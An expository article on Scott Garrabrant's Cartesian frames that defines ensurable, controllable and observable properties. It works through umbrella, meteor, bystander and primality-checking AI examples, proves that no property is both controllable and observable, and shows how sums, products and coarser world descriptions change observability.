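# Controllables and observables in Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames

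## Why Garrabrant replaced inputs and outputs, and what a Cartesian frame is

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical description of a choice. It lists the options open to an agent and the ways everything outside the agent could be, and gives the outcome of every pairing. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment), set out the idea in twelve posts on the forum LessWrong between 22 October and 11 November 2020. He tries to derive from this structure most of what people ordinarily mean by agency, including acting, observing, belonging to a larger agent, and persisting through time. He replaces an agent's outputs with *controllables*, roughly the facts the agent can make true or false, and its inputs with *observables*, the facts it can make its choices depend on.

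### The trouble with inputs and outputs

In the usual picture of an agent in AI research, which Garrabrant calls the cybernetic agent model, the agent sends actions to the environment, the environment sends observations back, and the exchange repeats. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power, has this form. The computation that picks AIXI's actions sits outside the world those actions affect, rather like a soul in Descartes, and interacts with that world only through the inputs and outputs in the definition.

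In an earlier piece, "Embedded Agency", Abram Demski and Garrabrant objected that a real agent, such as a person or a robot, is part of the world it acts on, so the sharp boundary is at best a convenient approximation. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post of the sequence, Garrabrant (2020) grants that the approximation is often useful and wants to keep what is useful in it, but raises three more specific objections to standard models. First, they take the agent, the environment and the channel between them as given, so they cannot derive them from anything else or say that they hold only roughly. Second, they commit to one division of the world into variables and cannot move to a coarser or finer one. Third, they handle overlapping agents badly. Game theory splits the world into players and everything else, and has no good way to represent a committee and one of its members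 as two agents at once.

The word "output" is ambiguous. When someone talks, the output could reasonably be the movement of the mouth or the words, and a theory built on outputs has to pick one. Garrabrant instead asks which facts about the world the agent can force to be true or false. These may include whether the mouth moves in a certain way, whether certain words come out, and further consequences. The theory then depends much less on exactly where we draw the agent's boundary.

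### The definition

A Cartesian frame is defined over a set W of possible worlds, each a complete outcome. It consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of environment states, and a rule that assigns a possible world, written a·e, to each option a and environment state e. When A and E are finite, the frame is a matrix with options as rows, environment states as columns and possible worlds as entries.

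*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), the slides for a talk of 25 October, includes both of the sequence's basic examples. In the first, the weather is either rain (r) or sun (s), and an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella (u) or not (n) without seeing the weather. This gives four possible worlds, such as "ur", in which the agent carries an umbrella and it rains.

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
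| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

In the second, the agent sees the weather before deciding. The environment states and the possible worlds stay as they were, but the agent now has four options:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** (always carry) | ur | us |
| **n** (never carry) | nr | ns |
| **u↔r** (carry exactly when it rains) | ur | ns |
| **u↔s** (carry exactly when it is sunny) | nr | us |

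The second matrix represents the agent's knowledge of the weather only as two extra rows. It has no input channel for what the agent sees out of the window, and no moment at which that information arrives.

Those extra rows also explain why Garrabrant avoids calling the elements of A "actions". An option is one way the agent can choose to be, and it may be a whole policy, with different behaviour in different circumstances. A chess player's option, for example, could be a complete strategy for the game, with whole games as the possible worlds. The matrix does not mark some options as basic and others as compounds. One could treat u and n as basic and the other two as compounds of them, or start from "match the rain" and "match the sun" and treat "always carry" as a compound.

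The columns can also be interpreted in different ways, either as states of the outside world or as the agent's uncertainty about which game it is playing. Nothing in the formal definition distinguishes the agent from the environment. Transposing the first umbrella matrix gives another Cartesian frame, in which the weather has the options and the person with the umbrella is the environment. So a frame describes how things look once someone has decided to treat part of the world as making choices, and it can't be used to determine whether that part is an agent.

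Anything the agent controls or observes is a property, meaning a subset S of W. Rain is the subset {ur, nr}, and carrying an umbrella is {ur, us}. In a richer W, controlling whether woolly mammoths exist would mean controlling the subset of all the worlds where they exist. Inputs and outputs are different kinds of thing in the cybernetic model, but here both become sets of worlds, so one can ask whether the agent controls a property and whether it observes that same property.

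The matrices do not include the chance of rain, whether the agent minds getting wet, or which row the agent will pick. Garrabrant states explicitly that the theory covers what an agent could do, and that any account of what it does or should do would have to be added. He assumes that the agent can choose freely among the rows and does not try to explain this ability.

A Cartesian frame separates agent from environment as cleanly as AIXI does, so the objection from "Embedded Agency" may still seem to apply. Garrabrant's reply is that the split is only one way of dividing up a set of worlds, W, that exists independently of it, and is no longer a feature of the world. Many frames can share the same W. One frame might treat a whole team as the agent, while another treats a single player as the agent and the rest of the team as environment. Any single frame is still dualistic, so whether this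 answers the objection depends on how much we can do with the relations between frames.

### Hutter, Pearl and the theory of games

Garrabrant sums up the approach as applying "reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's, with a motivation like Hutter's". The motivation is like Hutter's in that Garrabrant wants Cartesian frames to be a general-purpose way to think about agents, as the cybernetic model is, and eventually to replace that model.

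The objects come from game theory, where a game has two standard descriptions. The extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. The normal form is a table that lists each player's complete strategies and the resulting payoffs. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of a sum (here 12 units) and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In normal form, with the proposer's payoff first, it looks like this:

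| | Offer 6 | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept 6, accept 3** | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| **Accept 6, reject 3** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Reject 6, accept 3** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Reject 6, reject 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Converting a game tree to a table is routine. Garrabrant wants to know how much of the tree can be recovered from the table after erasing the labels and keeping only the pattern of which pairings lead to the same endpoint. Some of it seems recoverable here. The four rows contain every combination of a response to the high offer and a response to the low one, as one would expect if the responder hears the offer before answering. The second umbrella matrix has the same pattern. A Cartesian frame is a normal-form game with possible worlds in place of payoffs, and the hope is to infer time and information from it in the same way.

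Judea Pearl's work on causality is the precedent for this sort of recovery. Pearl starts with a joint probability distribution over many variables, which has no causal direction or time order, and shows how patterns of dependence within it can reveal a diagram of what causes what. In an interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021), Garrabrant described this step from statistical data to temporal structure as the part of Pearl's work worth building on. But Pearl's method needs the variables to be given at the outset, whereas Garrabrant holds that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. On this view, if X and X′ always take the same value, it makes no sense to ask which of the two a third variable depends on. The interview concerns a later framework, but Garrabrant already showed the same preference in the 2020 sequence, which starts from a bare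 set of worlds and leaves the variables to be derived.

### Comparing and combining frames

The sequence relies on four mathematical tools. None is new, because Cartesian frames are exactly what mathematicians call Chu spaces, as Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) note in *Cartesian Frames*, which presents the theory to philosophers. Garrabrant added the interpretation in terms of agents.

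**Equivalent frames.** Two frames are equivalent (Garrabrant's term is "biextensionally equivalent") if merging duplicate rows and duplicate columns makes them the same apart from labels. In the smallest example that Garrabrant and colleagues give, one frame has the rows w₁ w₂ w₃ and w₄ w₅ w₆, and the other has the same two rows plus a second copy of w₄ w₅ w₆. The extra row doesn't change what the second agent can bring about, because it leads to the same worlds as the row above it whatever the environment does. Likewise, if the umbrella carrier can also hum or keep quiet, and no world in W records the humming, then "umbrella, humming" and "umbrella, quiet" are duplicate rows, and the longer matrix is equivalent to the original.

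**Morphisms.** A morphism from frame C to frame D is a way for C's agent to stand in for D's. It consists of two maps that run in opposite directions. The map g takes each option of C to an option of D, and the map h takes each environment state of D back to one of C. Writing · for the rule of C and ⋆ for the rule of D, the maps must satisfy

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f

for every option a of C and every environment state f of D. In words: take an option from C and an environment state from D. One can translate the state back and look up the world in C's matrix, or translate the option forward and look it up in D's matrix, and the answer has to be the same.

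Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway, and then discovers a road through the countryside. The entries are numbers for how much she likes each outcome, used in place of possible worlds.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Countryside** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Her old frame is this matrix without its last row. A morphism from the old frame to the new one sends each road and each kind of weather to itself, and the condition holds trivially (the seaside in the rain is worth 1 in both matrices). There is no morphism from the new frame to the old one, because it would have to send the countryside road to one of the old roads, and the old matrix does not contain a 6.

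This is why Garrabrant takes a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. But suppose the driver doesn't find the new road and instead learns for certain that it will not rain. This removes the first column of her frame and adds no row, yet there is still a morphism from her old frame to the new one. An agent can therefore count as stronger either because it has more options or because it has fewer environment states to contend with.

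The sum of two frames, written C ⊕ D, describes an agent who picks which of two games to play and then plays it. The agent's options are the options of C and the options of D together. Each environment state is a pair, with one state from each game, because it must determine the outcome whichever game the agent picks. If C and D each have two rows and two columns, C ⊕ D has four rows and four columns.

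**Products.** In the product, C & D, the environment determines whether the agent faces C or D, so the agent has to be ready for both. Each option is a pair containing a plan for C and a plan for D, and the environment states are those of C together with those of D. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) illustrates the sum and the product with an AI supervisor that can take over either a mining robot or a drilling robot. The supervisor's frame is the sum if the supervisor chooses which robot to control, and the product if something in its environment, such as its human operator, chooses.

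The umbrella example shows the difference between the sum and the product. The story can be split into a rain game, with a single column containing ur and nr, and a sun game, with a single column containing us and ns. In the sum, the agent picks the game and therefore the weather, so the matrix is one column with all four worlds in it. In the product, the agent needs a plan for each kind of weather, which gives four options: umbrella in both, umbrella in neither, umbrella only in rain, and umbrella only in sun. Garrabrant's slides show that the resulting matrix is the same as the one for an agent who sees the weather before deciding whether to carry the umbrella.

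The idea that seeing something means being able to follow either of any two plans depending on it is older than the sequence. Garrabrant used it to define knowledge in *Knowledge is Freedom*, a post that was online by February 2018. Under that definition, an agent knows whether the sky is blue if, for any two policies it could follow, it could also follow the first when the sky is blue and the second when it is not. When a commenter asked why anyone would define knowledge in terms of choice, Garrabrant answered that a theory of decisions has to come before a theory of knowledge, or at least alongside it.

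## The umbrella cases: what an agent can control and what it can observe

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines control by what the agent can guarantee by choosing a single row of the matrix, and observation by which rows the agent can splice together. Let C be a frame with options A and environment states E, and let S be a property.

S is *ensurable* if some option makes it true in every environment state, so that a whole row lies inside S. It is *preventable* if some option makes it false in every environment state, so that a whole row lies outside S. A property that is both is *controllable*. In symbols, where ∃ reads "there is" and ∀ reads "for every":

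Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W | ∃a ∈ A, ∀e ∈ E: a·e ∈ S}

Preventing S is the same as ensuring its opposite, the set W∖S of all the worlds outside S, so the other two definitions can build on the first:

Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W | W∖S ∈ Ensure(C)}

Ctrl(C) = {S ⊆ W | both S and W∖S are in Ensure(C)}

These conditions are demanding because a single row has to work for every column, but the agent doesn't need to know which column it is in.

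Ensure has the same form as alpha-effectivity in game theory. Under the definition in *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026), a group of players can enforce a set of outcomes if they have a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in the set whatever everyone else does.

Observation requires conditional policies. Given two options a₀ and a₁, a third option a carries out "if S, do as a₀; otherwise do as a₁" when, for every environment state e,

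- if a·e ∈ S, then a·e = a₀·e, and
- if a·e ∉ S, then a·e = a₁·e.

Garrabrant writes if(S, a₀, a₁) for the set of all options that do this. S is *observable* if the set is never empty, whichever two options we start from:

Obs(C) = {S ⊆ W | ∀a₀, a₁ ∈ A, ∃a ∈ A: a ∈ if(S, a₀, a₁)}

If even one conditional policy is missing, S is unobservable. Whether S holds depends on the world that a itself produces, not on what a₀ or a₁ would have produced. The main theorem relies on this distinction.

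### Five frames

Take the carrier who decides without seeing the weather, whose matrix has the rows ur us and nr ns. The agent can ensure that it has the umbrella, {ur, us}, or that it doesn't, {nr, ns}. It can also ensure any larger set, such as {ur, us, nr}, which brings the total to seven. The preventable properties are those that miss a row entirely. There are seven of these as well: the same two pairs, the four single worlds and the empty set. Only the two pairs appear on both lists, so

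Ctrl = {{ur, us}, {nr, ns}}.

The agent controls whether it has an umbrella and nothing else. (Controllable properties always come in such pairs: if S is controllable, so is its opposite.)

To observe rain, {ur, nr}, the agent would need an option to carry the umbrella if it rains and leave it otherwise. That option would be the row ur ns, which the matrix doesn't have. The only observables are the two that every agent has: {}, the property that never holds, and W, the property that always holds.

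The carrier who sees the weather has that row and also nr us. It can therefore take its rain plan from any row and its sun plan from any other, which makes rain observable:

Obs = {{}, {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, W}.

Seeing the weather also adds to what the agent controls. It still controls whether it has the umbrella, and it now controls whether the umbrella matches the weather, so both {ur, ns} (a match) and {nr, us} (a mismatch) are controllable. An agent that can't see the weather might match it by luck but can't guarantee a match.

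Garrabrant then adds a third environment state, m, in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born. All the options in that column lead to the same world, since the agent is never there to carry an umbrella or leave it at home.

| | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | m |
| **n** | nr | ns | m |
| **u↔r** | ur | ns | m |
| **u↔s** | nr | us | m |

Every row now contains m, so an ensurable property must include m and a preventable one must exclude it. No property can be both, so Ctrl is empty. The possibility of a meteor has removed all four of the agent's controllables, including the umbrella.

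The agent can still ensure {ur, us, m}, which amounts to "if there is no meteor, I carry an umbrella". Garrabrant notes that one could instead count ensurables as the agent's outputs, which would avoid concluding that an agent has no outputs if its birth was not guaranteed. He emphasizes controllables anyway because they have other convenient features, and handles the meteor with a separate operation called *Assume*.

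*cartesian frames definitions*, a list of the sequence's main definitions, defines assuming S as keeping all the rows but only those columns in which S holds whatever the agent does. If S is "no meteor", {ur, us, nr, ns}, then column m disappears, leaving the matrix of the carrier who sees the weather, with its four controllables. So the agent has no controllables outright, but it has these four if we assume there is no meteor. The operation is useful only for things the environment determines. If we assume "the agent has an umbrella" in the first frame, both columns disappear, because neither rain nor sun guarantees an umbrella.

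The observables of the meteor frame are the eight sets that can be built from {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and {m}. The agent therefore "observes" whether the meteor strikes, even though it is never born if the meteor does strike. Observing this requires that, for any two options a₀ and a₁, some option does "if the meteor strikes, do as a₀; otherwise do as a₁". The option a₁ already does, because a₀ and a₁ both lead to m when the meteor strikes. The agent has no choices to make in that case, so it trivially meets every condition on those choices.

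The last two frames are the extremes. A powerless bystander has one option, and the environment settles everything:

| | ur | nr | us | ns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the only option** | ur | nr | us | ns |

The only row contains all four worlds, so the bystander can ensure only W and prevent only the empty set, and therefore controls nothing. But it observes all sixteen subsets of W. It has only one option, so a₀ and a₁ are always the same, and taking that option always satisfies "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁".

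Transposing the matrix gives an agent with full control, which amounts to the umbrella carrier and the weather acting as one:

| | the only state |
|---|---|
| **make it ur** | ur |
| **make it nr** | nr |
| **make it us** | us |
| **make it ns** | ns |

This agent can ensure any property that contains at least one world and prevent any property that excludes at least one world. So it controls every property except {} and W, which are the only two it observes.

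Counting properties in each frame gives the following:

| Frame | All properties | Ensurable | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the weather | 16 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Sees the weather | 16 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Possible meteor | 32 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Bystander | 16 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Full control | 16 | 15 | 14 | 2 |

The number of controllable properties plus the number of observable ones never exceeds the total number of properties, and is often much smaller. For the carrier who can't see the weather, twelve of the sixteen properties, including rain, are neither controllable nor observable.

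### How the sets grow and shrink

An agent that can ensure a property can ensure anything that follows from it. If it can ensure that mammoths exist, it can ensure that mammoths or cave bears exist. So any set that contains an ensurable set is also ensurable, and any subset of a preventable set is also preventable. Neither rule holds for controllable sets. The first carrier controls {ur, us}, but it can't prevent the larger set {ur, us, nr} and can't ensure the smaller set {ur}.

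Giving an agent more options, or removing environment states, never takes away a controllable. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) extends this to morphisms by showing that if there is a morphism from C to D, then D's agent can ensure and control everything that C's agent can. This formally supports reading a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. Garrabrant also shows that merging duplicate rows and columns changes neither the controllables nor the observables, so listing the humming umbrella carrier separately from the quiet one doesn't affect either.

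In the product C & D, the environment picks which game is played, so the agent can ensure exactly the properties it could ensure in both C and D. In the umbrella example, the agent can ensure any property that contains ur or nr in the rain game, and any that contains us or ns in the sun game. The properties it can ensure in both games are therefore those that contain at least one world from each pair. Each pair has three nonempty subsets, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 such properties, which matches the nine ensurables of the carrier who sees the weather.

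Observables are closed under "not", "and" and "or". The "not" case follows from swapping a₀ and a₁, because an agent that can do "if S, this; otherwise that" for every pair of options can also do it the other way round. The "or" case starts with an agent that observes both S and T, and any two options a₀ and a₁.

1. Because S is observable, there is an option a₂ that does "if S, do as a₀; otherwise do as a₁".
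2. Because T is observable, there is an option a₃ that does "if T, do as a₀; otherwise do as a₂".
3. If a₃ leads to a world in T, it has acted as a₀. If it leads to a world outside T, it has acted as a₂, and so as a₀ when that world is in S and as a₁ when it isn't. Either way a₃ does "if S or T, do as a₀; otherwise do as a₁".

"And" then follows from the other two, since "S and T" is the same as "not (not S or not T)".

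In a Cartesian frame, an agent that observes whether it is raining and whether it is windy also observes whether there is rain without wind. The definition excludes an agent that has both facts but fails to combine them. This differs from the usual picture of an agent, which separates what reaches the senses from what the agent works out afterwards.

Removing environment states never takes away a controllable or an observable, but adding options can take away an observable. An agent that always carries an umbrella has a matrix with the single row ur us. Because it has only one option, it observes everything, including rain. If it can also leave the umbrella at home, the matrix gains the row nr ns, and rain stops being observable because the agent now has a choice that it can't make depend on the weather. Adding u↔r isn't enough to fix this, because the agent still lacks the option "if it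 rains, do as n; otherwise do as u". That option is u↔s, and adding it as the fourth row makes rain observable again.

### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

The smallest frame in which the agent controls something has one column and two worlds:

| | e |
|---|---|
| **a₀** | w₀ |
| **a₁** | w₁ |

Let S be {w₁}. The agent controls S, since a₁ makes it true and a₀ makes it false. To observe S as well, the agent would need an option a that implements "if S, do as a₀; otherwise do as a₁". If a leads to w₁, then S holds, so a must act as a₀, which leads to w₀. If a leads to w₀, then S fails, so a must act as a₁, which leads to w₁. Both cases are contradictory, much like the sentence "this sentence is false", so adding options to the matrix wouldn't help.

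The same contradiction arises in any frame with a mixed column, meaning one that contains some worlds in S and some outside it. This is Garrabrant's lemma:

*If S is observable, then every column lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it.*

For the proof, suppose S is observable but some column e is mixed. Then some option a₀ puts a₀·e outside S, and some option a₁ puts a₁·e inside S. Since S is observable, some option a does "if S, do as a₀; otherwise do as a₁". If a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, then a·e = a₁·e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, so no column is mixed.

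The lemma gives a quick way to rule properties out, but a property can pass the test and still not be observable. For the carrier who can't see the weather, the column r lies entirely inside "rain" and the column s entirely outside it, so rain passes. The agent still can't observe rain, because the row ur ns is missing. For a property to be observable, the environment must settle it and the agent must have all the options that depend on it.

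The theorem now takes a few lines:

*If the environment has at least one state, no property is both controllable and observable.*

Suppose S were both controllable and observable, and pick any environment state e. Column e contains a world in S because S is ensurable, and a world outside S because S is preventable. The lemma forbids such a mixed column.

The theorem fails without its condition. If an agent has options but there are no environment states, any claim about what holds in every environment state is trivially true, so every property is both controllable and observable. Garrabrant later gave a slightly stronger version, in which frames of this kind are the only exceptions.

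An agent can both ensure and observe S only if S holds in every world that appears in the matrix. Since S is ensurable, some row lies entirely inside S, so every column contains at least one world from S. Since S is observable, no column mixes worlds inside and outside S, so every column lies entirely inside S. The same reasoning applied to the complement of S shows that if S is both preventable and observable, it holds in no world in the matrix.

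Control theorists use "controllable" and "observable" differently. They call a system controllable if suitable inputs can steer its internal state and observable if its outputs reveal that state, and one system can be both. In a Cartesian frame, the terms describe single properties, and no property can be both. Garrabrant takes this as a hint that what an agent observes comes before what it controls.

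### The all-powerful agent that observes nothing

Garrabrant himself raises an obvious objection to the two extreme frames. An agent that can bring about any world should count as observing everything if any agent does, yet here it observes only the two trivial properties. It also seems bizarre to say that a bystander who can't affect anything observes everything, when it would be more natural to call it powerless and blind.

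He replies that the theory is about which choices an agent can make, so the nearest thing it has to an input is whatever the agent can condition its choices on. Observing, in this sense, means having a set of options that is complete in a certain way, rather than doing something such as turning on the Weather Channel. A set with only one option is trivially complete, but an agent with too many options could use its control to falsify what it was conditioning on.

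This answers the objection fairly well for the agent with full control. Its frame has only one environment state, so it has nothing to find out before it chooses. If it wants an umbrella exactly when it rains, it picks ur or ns directly. It lacks policies such as "if it rains, make it sunny; if it is sunny, make it rain", and observing the weather would not make them available.

The reply fits the bystander less well. A rock in the same position would also observe all sixteen properties, so "observable" can't imply that any information reaches the agent. For both the bystander and the agent killed by the meteor, it means only that they have no decision for which the information is missing.

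"Not observable" is similarly ambiguous. The carrier who can't see the weather doesn't observe rain because it is ignorant in the ordinary sense, and adding two rows would make rain observable. The same carrier doesn't observe its own umbrella, but only because it decides whether to carry one, and adding rows wouldn't change that. Obs leaves out both properties, so telling the two cases apart requires checking whether any column is mixed.

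## Three further cases: dividing the agent, changing the level of detail, adding time

A week after the first post, Garrabrant restated control and observation in terms of whole frames and the morphisms between them. The new definitions are equivalent to the old ones, but they also show how to divide an observing agent into parts.

### The carrier who sees the weather, divided in two

Imagine a bystander who has only one option, plus a promise that the world will turn out to be in S. The bystander's frame is a single row that lists the worlds in S. An agent can ensure S exactly when there is a morphism from this frame to the agent's own. Let S be "the umbrella matches the weather", {ur, ns}:

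| | ur | ns |
|---|---|---|
| **the only option** | ur | ns |

A morphism from the bystander's frame to the frame of the carrier who sees the weather sends the bystander's one option to a row of the carrier's matrix, and each kind of weather to the world in that row under that weather. One such morphism sends the option to u↔r, rain to ur and sun to ns. The option can't go to "always carry", because that row's entry under sun is the world us, which the bystander's row doesn't contain.

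For control, take two bystanders, one promised S and the other promised not-S, and form the sum of their frames. The agent of the sum picks which promise applies, and the environment needs a world ready for either choice:

| | ur, nr | ur, us | ns, nr | ns, us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **match** | ur | ur | ns | ns |
| **mismatch** | nr | us | nr | us |

An agent controls S exactly when there is a morphism from this sum to its own frame. Here "match" goes to u↔r, "mismatch" to u↔s, rain to the first column and sun to the last. A morphism from a sum amounts to one morphism from each part, so the condition is again that S is both ensurable and preventable. The restatement also makes it obvious why a morphism from C to D carries C's controllables over to D, since composing it with the morphism from the sum to C gives a morphism from the sum to D.

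Sums are less well behaved when they are built from agents that each control nothing. Garrabrant originally claimed that the controllables of C ⊕ D are simply those of C together with those of D. Ramana Kumar, a reader who went on to check much of the sequence formally, refuted this in a comment with two frames over the worlds x and y:

| C | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | y | x |
| **a₂** | x | x |

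| D | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **b₁** | x | y |
| **b₂** | y | y |

C's agent can ensure x with its second row but has no row that avoids x. D's agent can avoid x but can't ensure it. So neither controls anything. The agent of the sum has all four rows:

| C ⊕ D | e₁, f₁ | e₁, f₂ | e₂, f₁ | e₂, f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | y | y | x | x |
| **a₂** | x | x | x | x |
| **b₁** | x | y | x | y |
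| **b₂** | y | y | y | y |

The agent can now guarantee x by playing C and guarantee y by playing D, so it controls {x}. Garrabrant deleted the claim and explained that early versions of the theory had dealt only with ensurables. The claim holds for ensurables unless one of the frames has neither options nor environment states. It fails for controllables because control requires two guarantees, and the two may come from different games.

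Observation uses the product instead of the sum. A property S is observable in C if C is equivalent to a product C₀ & C₁ in which C₀ contains only worlds in S and C₁ only worlds outside it. When S is rain, the two halves are the rain game and the sun game, whose product is the frame of the carrier who sees the weather:

| Rain half | r |
|---|---|
| **u** | ur |
| **n** | nr |

| Sun half | s |
|---|---|
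| **u** | us |
| **n** | ns |

The agent of the rain half chooses with a guarantee that it will rain, and the agent of the sun half chooses with a guarantee that it won't.

Each half keeps all of the carrier's rows and only one of its columns. Before we merge duplicates, each half has four rows and the product has sixteen, but those sixteen contain only four different rows, all of which the carrier already had. The carrier who can't see the weather divides into the same two halves but has only two rows, so recombining the halves produces an agent with more options than the original. Any frame without mixed columns can be divided this way, and S is observable when recombining the pieces gives the agent no new options.

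This agrees with the definition by conditional policies. An option in the product is a pair of plans, and "if S, do as (a₀, b₀); otherwise do as (a₁, b₁)" is the pair (a₀, b₁). The product also gives a quicker proof that no property is both controllable and observable when the environment has at least one state, since the half outside S could never ensure S.

### More than two possibilities, and the agent as a team

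An agent may need to tell more than two cases apart. Garrabrant therefore extended observation to finite partitions of W, and counts a partition as observable if each of its parts is. There is an equivalent condition in *cartesian frames definitions*. Let f be any rule that assigns an option to each part, and let v(w) be the part that contains the world w. The agent must have an option a_f such that, for every environment state e,

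f(v(a_f·e))·e = a_f·e.

If the agent follows a_f, the resulting world is in one of the parts, and the option that f assigns to that part would have led to the same world.

The worlds of the frame with the meteor divide into rain, sun and meteor. With four options, there are 4³ = 64 ways to assign an option to each part. One of them is "if it rains, never carry; if it is sunny, always carry; if the meteor strikes, match the rain", which the row u↔s implements. Each of the other 63 is also equivalent to one of the four rows, so the partition is observable. More generally, an agent that observes each part can build any three-way policy by nesting one two-way policy inside another, as in the proof for "or".

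In the product version, the agent is a set of agents who each live in only one part of the partition. Garrabrant's alternative treats it as a team whose members all live in the whole world but can only affect their own part of it. An agent is *powerless outside S* if, whenever one of its options leads to a world outside S, every other option would have led to the same world in that environment state. A partition is observable if the agent's frame is equivalent to that of a team with one member per part, each powerless outside that part. (The operation that combines members into a team is the tensor product, written ⊗.)

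For the umbrella carrier, the member responsible for rain has this frame:

| Rain member | r | us | ns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | ns |
| **n** | nr | us | ns |

If it is sunny, somebody else has already decided about the umbrella, so this member's choice makes no difference. The sun member's frame is the same with sun and rain swapped, so its columns are s, ur and nr. Each member has two options, so the team has four.

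An environment state of the team must specify which column each member faces for each choice the other makes, and both members must end up in the same world. Only two arrangements satisfy this. In the first, which is rain, the rain member faces r and the sun member faces ur or nr, depending on the rain member's choice. In the second, which is sun, the sun member faces s and the rain member faces us or ns, depending on the sun member's choice. The team's matrix is therefore the carrier's original matrix, with four rows and two columns.

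Garrabrant calls the product version "updateful" and the team version "updateless". An updateful agent that sees rain proceeds as if the sunny worlds did not exist, while an updateless one still considers them and becomes the part of itself whose choices matter only in the rain. In the product version, the rain half can ensure {ur}, which the whole carrier can't, because the carrier can't make it rain. In the team version, the rain member can ensure only {ur, us, ns}, meaning "if it rains, there is an umbrella", {nr, us, ns}, meaning "if it rains, there is no umbrella", and whatever follows from either. The carrier can ensure all of this too, so the rain member is a part of the carrier in a way that the rain half isn't.

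When observation is perfect, the two versions agree about what is observable. Garrabrant prefers the updateless (team) version because it works better when observation is only approximate. Suppose the carrier judges the weather through a dirty window and occasionally mistakes sun for rain. Its choice on seeing "rain" then slightly affects some sunny days. The team version can accommodate this, because a member that is almost powerless outside its part is still easy to make sense of. The product version would have the carrier rule out sunny days that do sometimes happen. This argument does not yet give a theory of approximate observation, because the matrices contain no probabilities with which to measure how small an effect is.

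Under another definition, the weather is observable if giving the agent control of it (internalizing) and then returning that control to the environment (externalizing) produces a frame equivalent to the original. This holds for the carrier who sees the weather, but the frame for the carrier who can't see it gains two rows.

### The AI that heats up when it thinks

All the frames so far take W as fixed, but the choice of W determines how much detail a frame records. The fifth post of the sequence, *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, shows that an agent can gain or lose observables when only the level of detail changes.

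A function p from a detailed set of worlds W to a coarser set V sends each world in W to the less detailed world it belongs to. Replacing every entry w in the matrix with p(w) gives a frame over V. The rows and columns stay, though some may become duplicates. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who can ask for chocolate or not, when the available fruit is either an apple or an orange and there may or may not be chocolate. If the worlds record which snack the person gets, there are four distinct columns. If they record only how much the person enjoys it, and apples and oranges are equally good, the kind of fruit no longer matters and two distinct columns remain.

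In the example from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Working out the answer takes a lot of energy and makes the AI hot. It can also answer without thinking and stay cold, or waste energy and then give a fixed answer. In the worlds below, the first letter shows whether the number is prime (P) or not (N), the second whether the answer is accurate (A) or inaccurate (I), and the third whether the AI is hot (H) or cold (C).

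| | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute, answer correctly** | PAH | NAH |
| **Compute, answer incorrectly** | PIH | NIH |
| **Don't think, say "prime"** | PAC | NIC |
| **Don't think, say "not prime"** | PIC | NAC |
| **Waste energy, say "prime"** | PAH | NIH |
| **Waste energy, say "not prime"** | PIH | NAH |

If we ignore heat and delete the third letter, the last two rows duplicate the two above them, which leaves

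| | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer correctly** | PA | NA |
| **Answer incorrectly** | PI | NI |
| **Say "prime"** | PA | NI |
| **Say "not prime"** | PI | NA |

This matrix has the same pattern as the one for the carrier who sees the weather. The AI can combine any answer for primes with any answer for non-primes, so it observes whether the number is prime.

When heat is recorded, the AI can't observe whether the number is prime. To do so, it would need a row for the policy "if the number is prime, do as the unthinking 'prime' option; otherwise do as the unthinking 'not prime' option". That row would be PAC NAC, where the AI always answers correctly and never warms up, but it doesn't exist. Each column contains four different worlds, so observing primality would take 4 × 4 = 16 different rows, and the AI has only six.

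The four hot rows alone contain every combination of hot outcomes, so an AI that always ran hot would observe primality even in the detailed description. Adding the two cold options makes primality unobservable, because the AI can't choose between the cold options based on a fact it would have to heat up to learn. The carrier likewise lost an observable by gaining the option of leaving the umbrella at home.

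Controllability doesn't change in this way. The AI controls whether its answer is accurate in both descriptions, since the first row guarantees an accurate answer and the second guarantees an inaccurate one. In general, let T be a property in the coarse description and S the matching property in the detailed one, so that a detailed world is in S exactly when its coarse version is in T. A row lies inside T exactly when the corresponding detailed row lies inside S, so the agent controls both or neither. (It also controls whether it gets hot, but the coarse description has no way to express that.)

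If S is observable in the detailed frame, it is also observable in the coarse one, but the converse can fail. Observability requires a conditional policy that is indistinguishable from one fixed option where S holds and from another where it doesn't. If the policy leads to exactly the same worlds as those options, it still does after we delete some of the detail. But two options that lead to the same coarse world may lead to different detailed ones, so whether the policy is indistinguishable from them depends on how much detail W includes.

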